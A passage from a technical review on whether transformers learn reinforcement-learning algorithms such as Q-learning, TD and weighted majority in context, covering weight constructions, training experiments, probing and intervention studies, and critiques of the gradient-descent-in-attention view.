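Rereading also takes more work, because the total number of reads over a run of T steps grows with T². In Mo and colleagues' test runs of 20,000 steps, reading every stored transition once at each step would mean about 200 million reads in each layer. With four actions, Anand and colleagues' input has 21 positions at every step, however long the run has been, so 20,000 steps would take 420,000 positions in total.

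How closely a network follows this count depends on its type of attention. Linear attention can sum the contributions of all transitions and then apply the sum to each column, so the work per pass grows in proportion to the history and the total grows with T². A causal softmax network can also keep the total on the order of T² by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens and comparing only the newest tokens with them. With bidirectional softmax attention, a new transition can change the vectors of all the earlier ones, so the network has to compare every pair again at each step, and the total grows with T³.

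A carried table has its own drawbacks, because its size depends on the task. For a grid of 10,000 squares with four actions, the table has 40,000 entries, and each pass has to process whole columns of 10,000 values. After 500 steps, the history contains only 500 transitions and takes up much less memory than the table.

The table also discards information. After Q-learning uses a transition, it can't reuse it when the value of the next state improves, and must wait until the agent makes the same move again. On the three-state chain, Q-learning therefore needs three trips, while rereading the history needs only one. Rereading can be the better choice when experience is hard to collect and computation is plentiful. Mo and colleagues compromise by carrying w from pass to pass and rereading only a window of the latest transitions. But each pass makes just one update from its window, so the network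 loses most of the benefit of replaying old data.

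## Training a transformer on the update itself

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist. Researchers have tested whether gradient descent finds them by training transformers of the same shape from random weights, using two kinds of training signal. With the first, the network learns to output the correct new parameter vector, as computed by a teacher algorithm. With the second, it learns to predict values accurately, and the training doesn't specify a method. In these experiments, training with a teacher produced weights that implement Q-learning, while training on prediction alone produced weights that implement TD, whose update involves no maximum.

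### A teacher that computes soft Q-learning

Mo and colleagues generate a new task for every training example. Each task has nine states, four actions and a discount of 0.5. The transition probabilities, the rewards, the features of the state-action pairs and the current parameter vector w are random. An agent takes 20 steps, usually choosing the action with the highest value under w. The teacher then applies one window Q-learning update to w, with a step size of 0.2 and a Boltzmann average at a temperature τ of 0.2 in place of the maximum.

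The loss is half the squared distance between the network's output and the teacher's new w. It contains no term for the attention weights or the best next action, so the network has to learn to compare actions from the comparison's effect on the final vector. Each example still supplies 36 numbers, whereas training on a Q-learner's actions alone reveals only which entry is largest.

Mo and colleagues trained each model on 46.4 million tasks, in batches of 32, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table shows the average results on new tasks.

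| Tasks seen (millions) | Error in the update | Greedy agreement | Attention scale (target 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 9.0% | 95.3% | 1.35 |
| 10.24 | 4.5% | 98.2% | 3.48 |
| 20.48 | 0.066% | 99.92% | 4.59 |
| 46.40 | 0.013% | 99.99% | 4.95 |

The error is relative to the size of the teacher's change to w, so a network that left w unchanged would have an error of 100%. Greedy agreement is the share of transitions in which the next action with the most attention also has the highest Q-value. The attention scale is the average diagonal entry of the matrix that compares w with the candidates' features. The construction sets it to 1/τ, which is 5 here.

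Of the three measures, greedy agreement is the weakest evidence that the network has learned the update. It was already above 95% when the attention scale was about a quarter of its target and the error on tabular tests, where the features are one-hot, was still 56%. The scale doesn't affect which action gets the most attention, so a head can give the most weight to the right action and still give far too much to the others. For next-state values of 2 and 4, a scale of 1.35 gives an average of 3.87, and a scale of 5 gives 3.9999.

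The attention scale and the update error are more informative. The final scale of 4.95 corresponds to a temperature of 0.202. The rest of the matrix is also nearly right, deviating from a multiple of the identity by only about 0.02% of the target's size. Gradient descent therefore learned the construction's comparison mechanism, including its temperature, from the output error alone.

The networks also performed well on tabular tests, although they had never trained on one-hot features. Their final error was 0.08% relative to the soft teacher, but 4.8% relative to Q-learning with a true maximum. With the random features used in training, the error relative to true-maximum Q-learning was only 0.64%. It was probably higher in the tabular tests because the Q-values were closer together. With random features, a Q-value is a sum of 36 random products and has a standard deviation of 2. In the tabular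 tests, each Q-value is a single number between −1 and 1, and the best two of four such numbers differ by only 0.4 on average. With gaps that small, a soft maximum at temperature 0.2 differs noticeably from the true maximum.

Small errors could still build up when the network runs on its own output. Mo and colleagues tested this on 512 new tabular tasks by feeding each new w into the next input for 1,000 passes. The resulting greedy policies had an average return of 0.479, compared with 0.480 for the soft teacher.

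But return is a poor measure of how closely a network matches Q-learning. In another experiment, with fewer trainable weights, networks trained at a temperature of 1 had an average return of 0.504, and those trained at 0.1 averaged 0.483. Window Q-learning with a true maximum averaged 0.474, so on these tasks a closer match to Q-learning went with a slightly lower return.

### What the network did not have to learn

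The initial weights gave the network a head start, as did the attention mask and the prepared input. Mo and colleagues divide the four weight matrices into blocks according to which part of a token each block reads and which part it writes. They gave sixteen blocks small random values and set all other weights to zero. For vectors of length 182, the sixteen blocks contain about 15,900 of the 132,500 weights, or 12%.

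The other weights then stay at zero throughout training. Mo and colleagues prove that the gradient for these weights is exactly zero on every example, because each weight either reads an empty part of a token or writes to a part that doesn't affect the output. The zeros outside the sixteen blocks therefore aren't evidence of learning, but the changes inside the blocks are. For instance, a 36 by 36 matrix of random numbers there became almost exactly 5 times the identity. The experiments do not show whether the same would happen if all the weights started at random values.

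The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. In the main experiment, the learning rate was very low after 25.6 million tasks, and the attention scale had almost stopped changing at 4.61. Raising the rate a hundredfold moved the scale to 4.89 but increased the update error from 0.06% to 0.74%, and lowering the rate again removed that error. After 10.24 million tasks, the smaller version of the network had an error of 3.2% with a constant learning rate and 0.04% with one that gradually fell.

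### Many sets of weights for the same update

Infinitely many sets of weights produce the same update, so training cannot recover one particular set. Mo and colleagues study this in the version of the network that keeps only the six essential blocks, where the weights can vary in two ways without changing the update.

The first is a scale factor c. The second layer multiplies each TD error by c and each feature vector by α/c, so c cancels in their product. In the two-state example, the first transition has a TD error of 3.6 and a step size of 0.5. The correction is 3.6 × 0.5 = 1.8 when c is 1, and 7.2 × 0.25 = 1.8 when c is 2.

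The second is a matrix L, which the first layer applies to the averaged next-action features before storing them. The second layer's weights can undo L, so L can be any invertible matrix. A learned L may look like random noise even if the network computes the update perfectly. Mo and colleagues therefore check products of matrices in which L and c cancel, instead of comparing each matrix with a fixed target.

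Together, these solutions form a manifold, a smooth curved surface on which the loss is zero everywhere. With 36 features, it has 1,297 dimensions in a space of 6,589 weights. Mo and colleagues prove that if gradient descent starts near this surface and takes small enough steps, the weights converge to a single point on it. A bound on their distance to that point shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

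The speed depends on how steeply the loss rises away from the surface. In directions where the loss hardly changes, the gradient is small and gradient descent corrects errors slowly. The training tasks must also be varied enough that every small departure from the surface changes the output on some of them. If all rewards were zero, for example, the network could never learn how much weight to give the reward. Mo and colleagues prove that their random tasks are varied enough.

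The theorem is narrower than the experiments in some respects. It covers only the six-block network, and it assumes that training starts near a solution and uses exact gradients averaged over all possible tasks. The experiments started with an attention scale close to zero and used batches of 32 tasks with the Adam optimiser, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight. Their success is therefore evidence that training from scratch can work, which the theorem doesn't show.

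### Why a sharper maximum takes longer to learn

For these random tasks, Mo and colleagues prove that the number of gradient steps needed to reduce the distance to the surface by a given factor grows as τ⁻⁵ in the worst case. Halving the temperature τ therefore multiplies this worst-case number by 32 at the same learning rate.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose two next actions have values that differ by x, and the better one gets weight p. If the attention scale increases slightly, the Boltzmann average rises at the rate

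p(1 − p) x²

When x is much larger than the temperature, p is almost 1 and the rate is close to zero, because the head already selects the better action and its exact sharpness hardly matters. When x is much smaller than the temperature, the rate is also close to zero, because x² is tiny. Only gaps close to the temperature provide much information about the correct scale. At a temperature of 0.2, the rate is 0.0079 for a gap of 0.2 but only 0.00018 for a gap of 2.

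For the informative gaps, the effect on the output is proportional to τ². The loss squares the error, so this effect contributes a factor of τ⁴. The share of cases with such small gaps is proportional to the temperature τ, which contributes another factor of τ. The curvature of the loss in this direction is therefore proportional to τ⁵, and the number of steps is proportional to 1/τ⁵.

The experiments fit this account. Mo and colleagues trained the six-block network at five temperatures, using 20.48 million tasks for each. The attention scale was almost exactly right at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, and was 4.992 instead of 5 at 0.2. At 0.1, it reached only 8.17 instead of 10. The other relations among the weights were accurate even at 0.1, with a combined error of less than 0.1%, so almost all the remaining error was in the attention scale.

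This error mattered little on the training distribution because the weight was hard to learn for the same reason: it had little influence on the output. The network trained at a temperature of 0.1 still reproduced its teacher's update to within 0.08%. It was also closer to true Q-learning than the network trained at 0.2, with an error of 0.26% compared with 0.64%. The wrong scale would matter more on tasks with many near-ties between actions.

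These experiments all used windows of 20 transitions, but Mo and colleagues also trained a version on single transitions at a temperature of 0.2. This version was trained to match the ordinary Q-learning update with a soft maximum, without averaging over a window. On tabular tests, the network reproduced this update with an error of 0.085%. Training can therefore also find the one-transition update, although the attention scale was less accurate than with longer windows.

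### The same approach with SARSA

Liang and Lai earlier used a similar teacher to train a single layer of linear attention on SARSA. Their tasks also had nine states, four actions and random features. The loss fell roughly exponentially towards zero, and after 5,000 tasks the cosine similarity between the learned weights and those in the construction was 1.000. They got the same result for their actor-critic update, and the predicted structure also appeared when they trained on versions of MountainCar, a control problem with continuous states.

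SARSA is an easier target because it has no maximum to compute. Its solutions differ only by a scale factor like c, so they form a curve instead of a surface with more than a thousand dimensions.

During training, each new window starts from the teacher's w, so the network never has to work with its own errors. At test time it does, but its returns on 100 new tasks still stayed close to the teacher's. Liang and Lai also tested the network on a cliff-walking task, which has a regular structure, unlike the random training tasks. The network matched the teacher's return to two decimal places and found the shortest safe path around the cliff.

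Like the later theorem of Mo and colleagues, Liang and Lai's convergence theorem requires training to start near a solution. It shows that the loss then falls exponentially under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its conditions on the tasks are more detailed. Features, rewards and parameters must be bounded, and the parameters, transitions and TD errors must vary in every relevant direction. Errors in the weights that compute the scores must also not systematically cancel errors in the weights that apply them. Liang and Lai check these conditions by estimating the relevant quantities from their training data.

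When Liang and Lai replaced linear attention with a nonlinear kind, two ReLU heads matched the teacher, but a single ReLU head or a softmax variant did not, probably because neither can produce the negative weights that negative TD errors require. Two ReLU heads can, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The linear second layer in Mo and colleagues' network therefore seems to make the update easier to learn as well as to analyse.

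In both sets of experiments, the teacher defines the function to be learned, and the restricted architecture leaves few ways to compute it. So the results can't show that a network would learn SARSA or Q-learning without these constraints.

### TD learning without a teacher for the update

In their experiments on multi-task TD, Wang and colleagues trained one network to predict values in many random tasks, without showing it examples of an algorithm for processing the context. Training moves each predicted value towards the next reward plus the network's own discounted prediction for the next state. The network can use any method that computes good values.

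The tasks were random versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value prediction. The network had three linear attention layers that shared two 9 by 9 matrices, and all 162 weights were trainable. After training on 4,000 tasks, the weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the TD construction, apart from scaling. One matrix had a single large entry, and the other had one diagonal of negative numbers and one of positive numbers.

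This is more surprising than the results with a teacher, because the network could have used a different algorithm. Wang and colleagues prove that the same architecture can implement the residual gradient method, which multiplies each TD error by φ(s) − γφ(s′) instead of φ(s). Training nevertheless led to TD. (TD also usually works better than the residual gradient method when researchers apply the two directly.)

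Single-layer networks learned simpler weights that ignore the value of the next state. Because w starts at zero, that value contributes nothing in the first round, so these weights compute the same output as the full construction. Networks with two, three or four layers, which can benefit from next-state values in later rounds, learned the full construction.

The tasks had to vary here too. TD did not emerge when Wang and colleagues kept the transition probabilities or the features the same in every task. A network can store facts about such tasks in its weights, which makes a general learning method less necessary. With varied tasks, they report the same overall conclusion for softmax attention and for tasks based on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart.

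Their theory explains part of the pattern in the weights. It assumes random features whose distribution stays the same if two features swap places or one changes sign. Under this symmetry, positive and negative updates to a weight that links two different features cancel on average once the weights have the right form. The remaining weights are multiples of the identity. But the proof covers only a single layer, and the set of weights it describes includes some that do not implement TD.

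### Why accurate prediction can lead to TD weights

The training method uses TD, so the network might have copied it. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues test this by also training networks with Monte Carlo targets. A Monte Carlo target is the discounted sum of the rewards that actually follow a state, here over 200 simulated steps, so it involves no bootstrapping. They trained 30-layer networks with shared weights on 20,000 tasks and ran each method 20 times. Both methods produced the TD weights. Networks can therefore learn to bootstrap in the forward pass even when they are trained on targets that involve no bootstrapping.

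The same paper offers an explanation based on the training loss. For both methods, it considers the size of the average change that training would make to the weights. The paper proves that, for the TD weights, this size approaches zero, its lowest possible value, as the number of layers L grows, so these weights are a global minimiser in that limit. The prediction error shrinks at least as fast as γ^L, while the gradient that multiplies it grows no faster than L², so their product goes to zero.

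This theorem guarantees little about networks of the size tested. With a discount of 0.9, the main factor in the bound, γ^L (L² + L)/2, is about 20 for 30 layers and 0.13 for 100 layers, before multiplying by further constants. The proof also assumes a special input that lists every state once with its exact transition probabilities, and that only certain weights can be nonzero.

The theorem also does not single out TD. With such complete input, a network that closed only half of each gap would also predict the true values in the limit of infinite depth. Full steps have an advantage in a finite network because they converge faster. With 30 layers and a discount of 0.9, full steps are guaranteed to reduce the largest error to about 4% of its initial size, while half steps are only guaranteed to reduce it to about 21%. Limited depth may therefore help explain why training settles on particular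 weights, but the theorem does not capture this effect.

*Beyond Linear Attention* extends this work to standard softmax attention. It proves that the weights for its softmax version of TD are a global minimiser of a pretraining loss, and reports that these weights emerge in experiments. This removes the important simplification of linear attention, but the task is still policy evaluation.

Even if certain weights provably minimise the loss, training may not reach them. The loss surface may have other minima, or regions so flat that progress almost stops. For Mo and colleagues' network at a temperature of 0.1, for example, a known formula gives weights with zero loss, but after 20.48 million tasks the attention scale was still 18% too low. In the work on TD, the quantity minimised in the proofs is zero wherever the average update vanishes, even if small disturbances would drive training away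 from that point.

The corresponding experiment for Q-learning would train a network only to collect reward or to predict optimal action values, then look for an attention head that finds the best next action. The TD results make such a head more plausible, but they are not direct evidence that a transformer would learn to take the maximum over next-action values.

### Q-learning outside the forward pass

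Some methods with similar names use Q-learning outside the forward pass. In ordinary deep Q-learning, the training program computes the Q-learning target, a calculation called the Bellman backup, and changes the network's weights to bring its prediction closer to that target. The forward pass only has to output good Q-values and can compute them in any way.

According to Mo and colleagues, *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2026) combines context-based value estimates with dynamic programming and policy extraction to improve on recorded data from mediocre agents. The dynamic programming backups help train the network, but the method does not require the forward pass to perform them. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning* (2026) retrieves relevant transitions and uses them to infer local Q-functions. Both methods aim to get good decisions from existing data, and neither tries to identify the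 algorithm inside the network.

Success with such a method is therefore not evidence that a transformer runs Q-learning in its forward pass. The Monte Carlo experiment shows that the algorithm used in training can differ from the one inside the network.

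## Whether the constructions explain what trained models learn

Suppose a trained transformer does better at a new task as its input fills with experience. To conclude from the constructions that it is running Q-learning, one needs five premises:

1. Some setting of the weights makes the network run Q-learning.
2. Training can reach such a setting.
3. The model chooses the actions that Q-learning would choose.
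4. Its internal vectors contain the quantities that Q-learning uses, such as Q-values and TD errors.
5. Those quantities cause its choices, in the way the algorithm prescribes.

The constructions show only that suitable weights exist. This is weak evidence that any particular trained model runs Q-learning, because researchers have also constructed transformer weights for SARSA, actor-critic updates, TD learning and UCB-VI, and showing that a network could run one of these algorithms gives no reason to think it learned that one rather than another. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) separates the question of whether weights that implement gradient descent exist from the question of whether training finds them.

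Anand and colleagues study Q-learning and a simpler problem. The simpler problem is a good test of the whole argument because they have both a construction and detailed measurements of a trained network for it.

### Weighted majority in a transformer

In this problem, several experts each predict 0 or 1 in every round. The learner sees their predictions, makes its own, and then sees the correct answer. The weighted majority algorithm starts each expert with a weight of 1 and multiplies that weight by a constant e^η, greater than 1, each time the expert is right. The probability it assigns to the answer 1 is the share of the total weight held by experts predicting 1.

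Suppose each correct prediction doubles an expert's weight, so that η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. After five rounds, three experts have been right 4, 2 and 1 times, so their weights are 16, 4 and 2. If the first expert now predicts 1 and the other two predict 0, the probability of 1 is 16/22, or about 0.73, even though most experts predict 0.

The construction keeps the logarithms of the weights in a single context slot:

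slot = 2.77 u(e1) + 1.39 u(e2) + 0.69 u(e3)

An attention head uses this vector as its query and the experts' embeddings as keys, so each expert's score is its log-weight. The exponential in the softmax turns the scores back into the weights 16, 4 and 2, and dividing by their sum gives exactly the weighted vote. Once the answer is known, another head adds 0.69 to the coefficient of every expert who was right. In a test with four experts and 500 rounds, the hand-wired network's probabilities differed from the algorithm's by at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹².

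Softmax attention fits weighted majority even better than it fits Q-learning, because weighted majority uses the exponential and doesn't need a maximum. If an elegant construction were a good guide to what training finds, we would expect training to find weighted majority here.

### What training found instead

Anand and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 126,000 weights on sequences with four experts, each with a fixed accuracy drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.9. The network had one continuous context slot, as in the construction, but the training loss depended only on predicting the correct answer, so training did not specify what the slot should contain.

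A Bayes-optimal learner does better on such data than weighted majority. It estimates each expert's accuracy q from its record and weights its vote by the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). If all accuracies are equally likely at first, the estimate is the number of correct predictions plus 1, divided by the number of rounds plus 2. For the three experts above, this gives 5/7, 3/7 and 2/7, with log-odds of 0.92, −0.29 and −0.92. A negative value makes the expert's prediction evidence for the opposite answer. If all three experts predict 0, weighted majority assigns the answer 1 a probability of 0, while the Bayes learner assigns it 0.57. Yet both learners need to store only how often each expert has been right.

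The table compares the trained network with these algorithms. Regret is the number of mistakes minus the number made by the best single expert. The last column is for sequences in which one expert is right less than 10% of the time, which never happened in training.

| Learner | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Accuracy with a misleading expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | −21.1 | 81.6% |
| Bayes learner | −27.9 | 93.5% |
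| Weighted majority | 4.9 | 60.2% |
| Unweighted majority vote | 144.1 | 38.0% |

Anand and colleagues also examined the 32% of rounds on which the Bayes learner and the unweighted vote disagreed. The networks from their two training runs matched the Bayes learner on 85% and 96% of these rounds. This rules out an unweighted vote but is weaker evidence against weighted majority, which also departs from the unweighted vote when one expert has a much better record than the rest. The misleading expert provides stronger evidence against weighted majority, which can only ignore such an expert because its weights are always positive, whereas the trained network evidently used the expert's predictions in reverse.

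The network did so less effectively than the Bayes learner in the table, perhaps because the Bayes learner allows for any accuracy between 0 and 1, while the lowest accuracy in the network's training was 0.3 (log-odds of −0.85). If the network had learned this limit, it would give only moderate weight to the reverse of a misleading expert's prediction, even after the expert had been wrong in nearly all of 100 rounds.

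The experiment also shows that training can fail to find a good solution. In a second version of the network, the slot could hold only one token from a vocabulary of 311, or 8.3 bits of memory. This version did no better than the unweighted vote. But a hand-designed form of weighted majority that uses 8 bits has a regret of only 14.6 after 1,000 rounds, so the memory was enough for a much better learner. Giving the network 16 such tokens did not help. Two kinds of recurrent network with continuous memory, trained on the same data, reached regrets of −26.7 and −23.9. Good performance on this problem therefore doesn't depend on the attention mechanism that makes the construction neat.

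Anand and colleagues then changed the data so that weighted majority was optimal. In each sequence, one hidden expert determined the answers, and each answer had a 20% chance of being flipped. The hidden expert is therefore wrong with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8, so by Bayes' rule each mistake should make an expert's weight four times smaller relative to that of an expert who was right.

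In one of the two training runs, the model learned this rule almost exactly. Its probabilities differed from those of weighted majority by 0.0015 on average in rounds 51 to 200, and by 0.0016 up to round 500, far beyond the length of the training sequences. In the other run, the model's probabilities differed by 0.065, about as much as those of weighted majority with a standard but much smaller η.

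Close agreement on typical sequences is not enough to implement the algorithm, which requires agreement for every memory and every input. Weighted majority has a guaranteed bound on its log loss, the sum over all rounds of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. With this η and four experts, its loss never exceeds the best expert's by more than ln 4, or about 1.39, for any sequence of answers. When an adversary chose each answer after seeing the trained model's prediction, the model's loss exceeded the best expert's by 47 within 500 rounds.

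The simplest reading is that training found a rule suited to the training data, which resembled weighted majority only when weighted majority was the best choice. This counts against Q-learning as a general explanation. A tabular Q-learner starts every task with an empty table and ignores everything the tasks have in common, so it is rarely the best learner for a known family of tasks. Training a network only to collect reward favors a better method.

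Choosing the same actions as a Q-learner is particularly weak evidence that a trained model implements Q-learning. On an early version of the data that Anand and colleagues generated for training a network to imitate a Q-learner, a learner that ignored all future rewards would have chosen the same action as the Q-learner on 97.6% of steps.

### Quantities a probe can read and quantities the model uses

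A linear probe on the expert-prediction network's slot recovers each expert's number of mistakes almost perfectly, even in rounds 201 to 400. The slot also keeps old results without discounting them, as the construction does. These findings satisfy the premise about internal quantities for weighted majority, but they satisfy it equally well for the Bayes learner, which uses the same counts.

A probe can also predict a quantity that the network does not store. A second probe, for the experts' log-odds, explained 90% of the variance in rounds 31 to 95, but after round 95 its predictions were worse than guessing the average. The log-odds are a curved function of the counts, and a straight line fits a short piece of a curve well, so the probe was probably reading the counts and converting them approximately to log-odds.

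Anand and colleagues tested whether the network uses the slot by changing its contents. They ran two sequences with different best experts for 50 rounds, then replaced the slot's contents in the second sequence with those from the first and continued the second sequence. On rounds where the two experts disagreed, the networks from the two runs followed the first sequence's best expert 92% and 93% of the time, compared with 6% and 7% without the swap. After 20 more rounds, during which new results accumulated in the slot, they still followed that expert 74% and 80% of the time.

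In a second intervention, moving the slot's vector along the probe direction for one expert's mistakes lowered the share of decisions that followed that expert from 61% to 27%. Moving the vector the same distance in a random direction left the share at 42% to 43%.

These results are strong because they show that the recorded counts cause the decisions, but they don't show how the network turns counts into a vote. Transplanting the record of a good expert would have much the same effect on weighted majority as on the Bayes learner. To tell the two apart, one could write a record of almost constant mistakes into the slot and see whether the network votes against that expert or ignores it.

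The trained network's internal layout also differs from the construction in at least one respect. The position that updates the slot already attends to the experts' results in the first layer, whereas in the construction it reads them in the second. Many different weights can compute the same update, so this difference does not by itself imply that the network computes a different one, but it is a reason not to treat the construction as a layer-by-layer description of the trained network.

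Evidence from larger networks also favours interventions over reading alone. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. Nadaf estimated each internal component's importance from how much it added to the final score, and also measured it by changing the component and observing the result. The rank correlation between the estimates and the measurements was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so the estimates did not reliably predict the effect of changing a component.

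The evidence is thinner for Q-learning itself. Anand and colleagues trained a network to imitate a Q-learner's actions. A probe can recover the teacher's Q-values from this network's slots, but it can also recover how often the agent has tried each action. The vectors the network writes to its slots keep a roughly constant length, whereas Q-learning's corrections shrink as its estimates improve. The swap and steering experiments were on the expert-prediction network, not this one.

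### What constructions are good for

A similar dispute arose earlier over gradient descent. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues constructed a linear-attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input, and found that trained single-layer networks behaved the same way. Some readers took this to explain how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

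In the forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine, who runs the discussion group AI Safety Tokyo, accepts the single-layer result but rejects that conclusion, because two models can make the same predictions without running the same algorithm. Blaine argues that a single linear layer can compute so few functions that a match is not very surprising, and that the match became worse in more realistic networks. Deeper linear networks followed a variant of gradient descent with an extra adjustable parameter, and networks with softmax attention never matched completely. Blaine also argues that a language model has usually learned the answer to a question such as "What is the capital of Germany?" in training, and needs the examples in the prompt only to identify what kind of answer is wanted.

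The post more harshly criticises a second paper from 2022, which rearranged the formula for linear attention to look like a gradient update. The same algebra applies to any linear attention layer, whatever its weights, so it can't show what a particular layer has learned. The paper also didn't identify a function that the supposed gradient descent was minimising.

One commenter replied that the variant with the extra parameter is close to what one would expect from gradient descent on linear regression. That makes the variant look less like an arbitrary curve fit, though the comment doesn't address the objection about softmax.

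Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) give a fuller defence in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They argue that constructions "generate testable hypotheses" about trained networks, and they test several of these hypotheses in networks with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and LayerNorm. The networks learned to predict the next item in sequences from simulated physical systems, without explicit training on regression.

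Their construction needs each position to hold both an input and the value that followed it. The networks receive these one at a time, so an early layer would have to combine neighbouring items. Probes and attention patterns confirmed that the first layer does this. The construction also implies that later attention layers should work almost linearly. Replacing one with a linear layer made little difference when the inputs had enough dimensions, but replacing the first layer did more damage.

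Von Oswald and colleagues also compared networks of three and seven layers with three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm. As the context grew, the errors of both fell in nearly the same way. This is more convincing than the earlier fit because they tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to resemble the networks.

The theory also explains a mistake that a trained network made on ordinary regression problems. The network received inputs and answers in alternation, and its error at first rose as it saw more examples. Its first layer was pairing every two neighbouring items, so it also paired each answer with the next, unrelated input. A least-squares learner trained on the same false pairs made the same mistake.

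Some of the other evidence is weaker. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the next item becomes easier to read from the network's vectors in later layers, and interpreted this as gradual optimisation. But as Blaine noted about similar evidence from language models, later layers of any network should contain more useful features for predicting its output. A probe for a transformed version of the input is more informative, because the construction requires that quantity and other methods might not.

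It is unclear whether these results carry over to language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an early open language model. Putting examples in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities differently from running gradient descent on the same examples. They also found that the hand-built weights in the theoretical work have properties that real language models lack, and concluded that the equivalence of the two kinds of learning "remains an open hypothesis".

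Q-learning constructions can yield similarly specific tests. In the two-state example, the first transition produces a correction of 1.8. Raising the stored value of the best next action from 4 to 5 should increase the correction by 0.45, the product of the step size and the discount. Raising the other next action's value from 2 to 3 should not change the correction. Under SARSA, the correction would change only when the edited value belongs to the action the agent takes next. For a learner that averages over actions, both edits would change it. A researcher who found directions for these values in a trained network could make the edits and measure how the correction changes. Mo and colleagues come closest to such a result by checking the learned weights directly, but they had trained the network on the update itself.

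### Memory, inference and shortcuts

The most detailed study of a rival mechanism is by Fang and Rajan. They trained a three-layer transformer by decision pretraining, a method Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each task, the network receives a record of exploration and a current state, and learns to predict the optimal action in that state. In new grids, the trained network often took a direct path to the goal after a single reward. A tabular Q-learner that replayed the same record until its values converged did considerably worse.

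Fang and Rajan looked for signs of a value function. In the grid, a probe could read the value of the current state accurately, but this is weak evidence for Q-learning because the probe worked better when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal than when they defined it by the moves available to the agent. In the branching mazes, a probe could read the values only within two or three steps of the goal, too short a range to guide the agent through the whole maze.

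Fang and Rajan also tested whether the network plans. A network that plans a route when it has to act should need the transitions between its current state and the goal. When they blocked attention from the current state to those transitions, the network still chose correctly. It relied mainly on records of places near the agent or near the goal.

The proposed explanation for the grid is that the early layers work out where each state lies in the plane, the second layer computes the angle to the goal, and the network picks an action in that direction. Probes can read both position and angle, and blocking attention to records near the agent or the goal harms the second layer in particular. The mechanism also explains how the network finds shortcuts through squares it has never visited. It found them in more than 60% of the relevant tests, compared with the 2% expected of an agent that moves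 at random.

In the largest maze, which has 127 states, moving back towards the root is optimal in all but six states, which lie on the path from the root to the goal. The network seems to mark the recorded transitions on this path. When the agent is in one of the six states, the last layer can find the right action in the marked transition. Otherwise, the agent moves towards the root by default. In the last layer, attention to the current state's records alone was enough to choose correctly.

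This marking somewhat resembles Q-learning because it links transitions backwards from the reward, much as bootstrapping carries values back through a chain. But a mark on a path is not a discounted value, and the account involves no step size or correction of an earlier estimate. The marking also happens before the network processes the current state, so the blocking experiments don't rule out that the network did some planning while reading the record. Fang and Rajan describe the strategy as storing partial results alongside the memories, and distinguish it from both standard value learning and standard planning.

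The tasks favoured such shortcuts because every grid had the same layout, and only the goal and the codes for the states changed. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that TD learning did not emerge when the transition probabilities stayed the same across training tasks.

Posterior sampling is a more abstract account of decision pretraining. A network that minimises its training loss perfectly outputs the probability that each action is optimal, given the record D:

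P(a is optimal in s | D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · 1[a is optimal in s for task τ]

The sum runs over all possible tasks τ, and the last factor is 1 or 0, assuming each state has one optimal action. Drawing an action from these probabilities is the same as drawing a task that fits the record and taking the best action for that task. If the record leaves two goal locations equally likely, one to the left and one to the right, the network should go each way half the time.

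This explains why such a network can learn so much faster than Q-learning, since it starts with knowledge of which tasks are likely. But the formula describes only an ideal network's output, which real networks may approximate in many ways. Fang and Rajan's geometric shortcut could be one, and using Q-values could in principle be another. The Bayes-optimal expert predictor likewise specifies the best output for the training data but not the circuit that produces it.

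Even in algorithm distillation, which trains a network on recorded runs of a reinforcement learning algorithm, the network may only need to work out which task it faces. In the Dark Room task of Laskin and colleagues, an agent searches a 9 by 9 room for an invisible goal that stays in the same place across episodes, so there are only 81 possible tasks. The network could have the agent wander until an episode in its input ends in a reward, then return to that spot in every later episode. This would produce a rising learning curve without a Q-table, bootstrapping or any general way of learning from reward.

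The comparison with training on expert demonstrations doesn't settle the question. Networks trained only on successful episodes did not learn to adapt, but those episodes contain hardly any failures, so the network has little chance to learn what to do after a wrong guess. A better test would be a new task with a different structure, such as one where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door. The bandit experiment with reversed best arms is stronger evidence for learning from reward, but averaging payoffs would be enough there too.

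According to *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Min and colleagues argued similarly in 2022 that language models acquire their reasoning in pretraining and only adapt it to the format of the examples in the prompt.

### Signs of temporal-difference learning in a language model

The most direct evidence from a language model comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text. In one task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. In each of 100 experiments, it played 30 episodes, the first seven with random actions, and it often found the best route. The 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

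Demircan and colleagues fitted three simple learners to the model's choices. Q-learning fitted best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). A learner that used only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and one that repeated frequent actions scored 5,745. The gap between the first two is too large to be chance and implies that the model took later rewards into account. But the gap is small per action: Q-learning gave the model's actions only about 3% more probability on average. Other strategies would also take later rewards into account. In a task this small, with fixed outcomes, the model could just remember which pair of moves earned the most reward.

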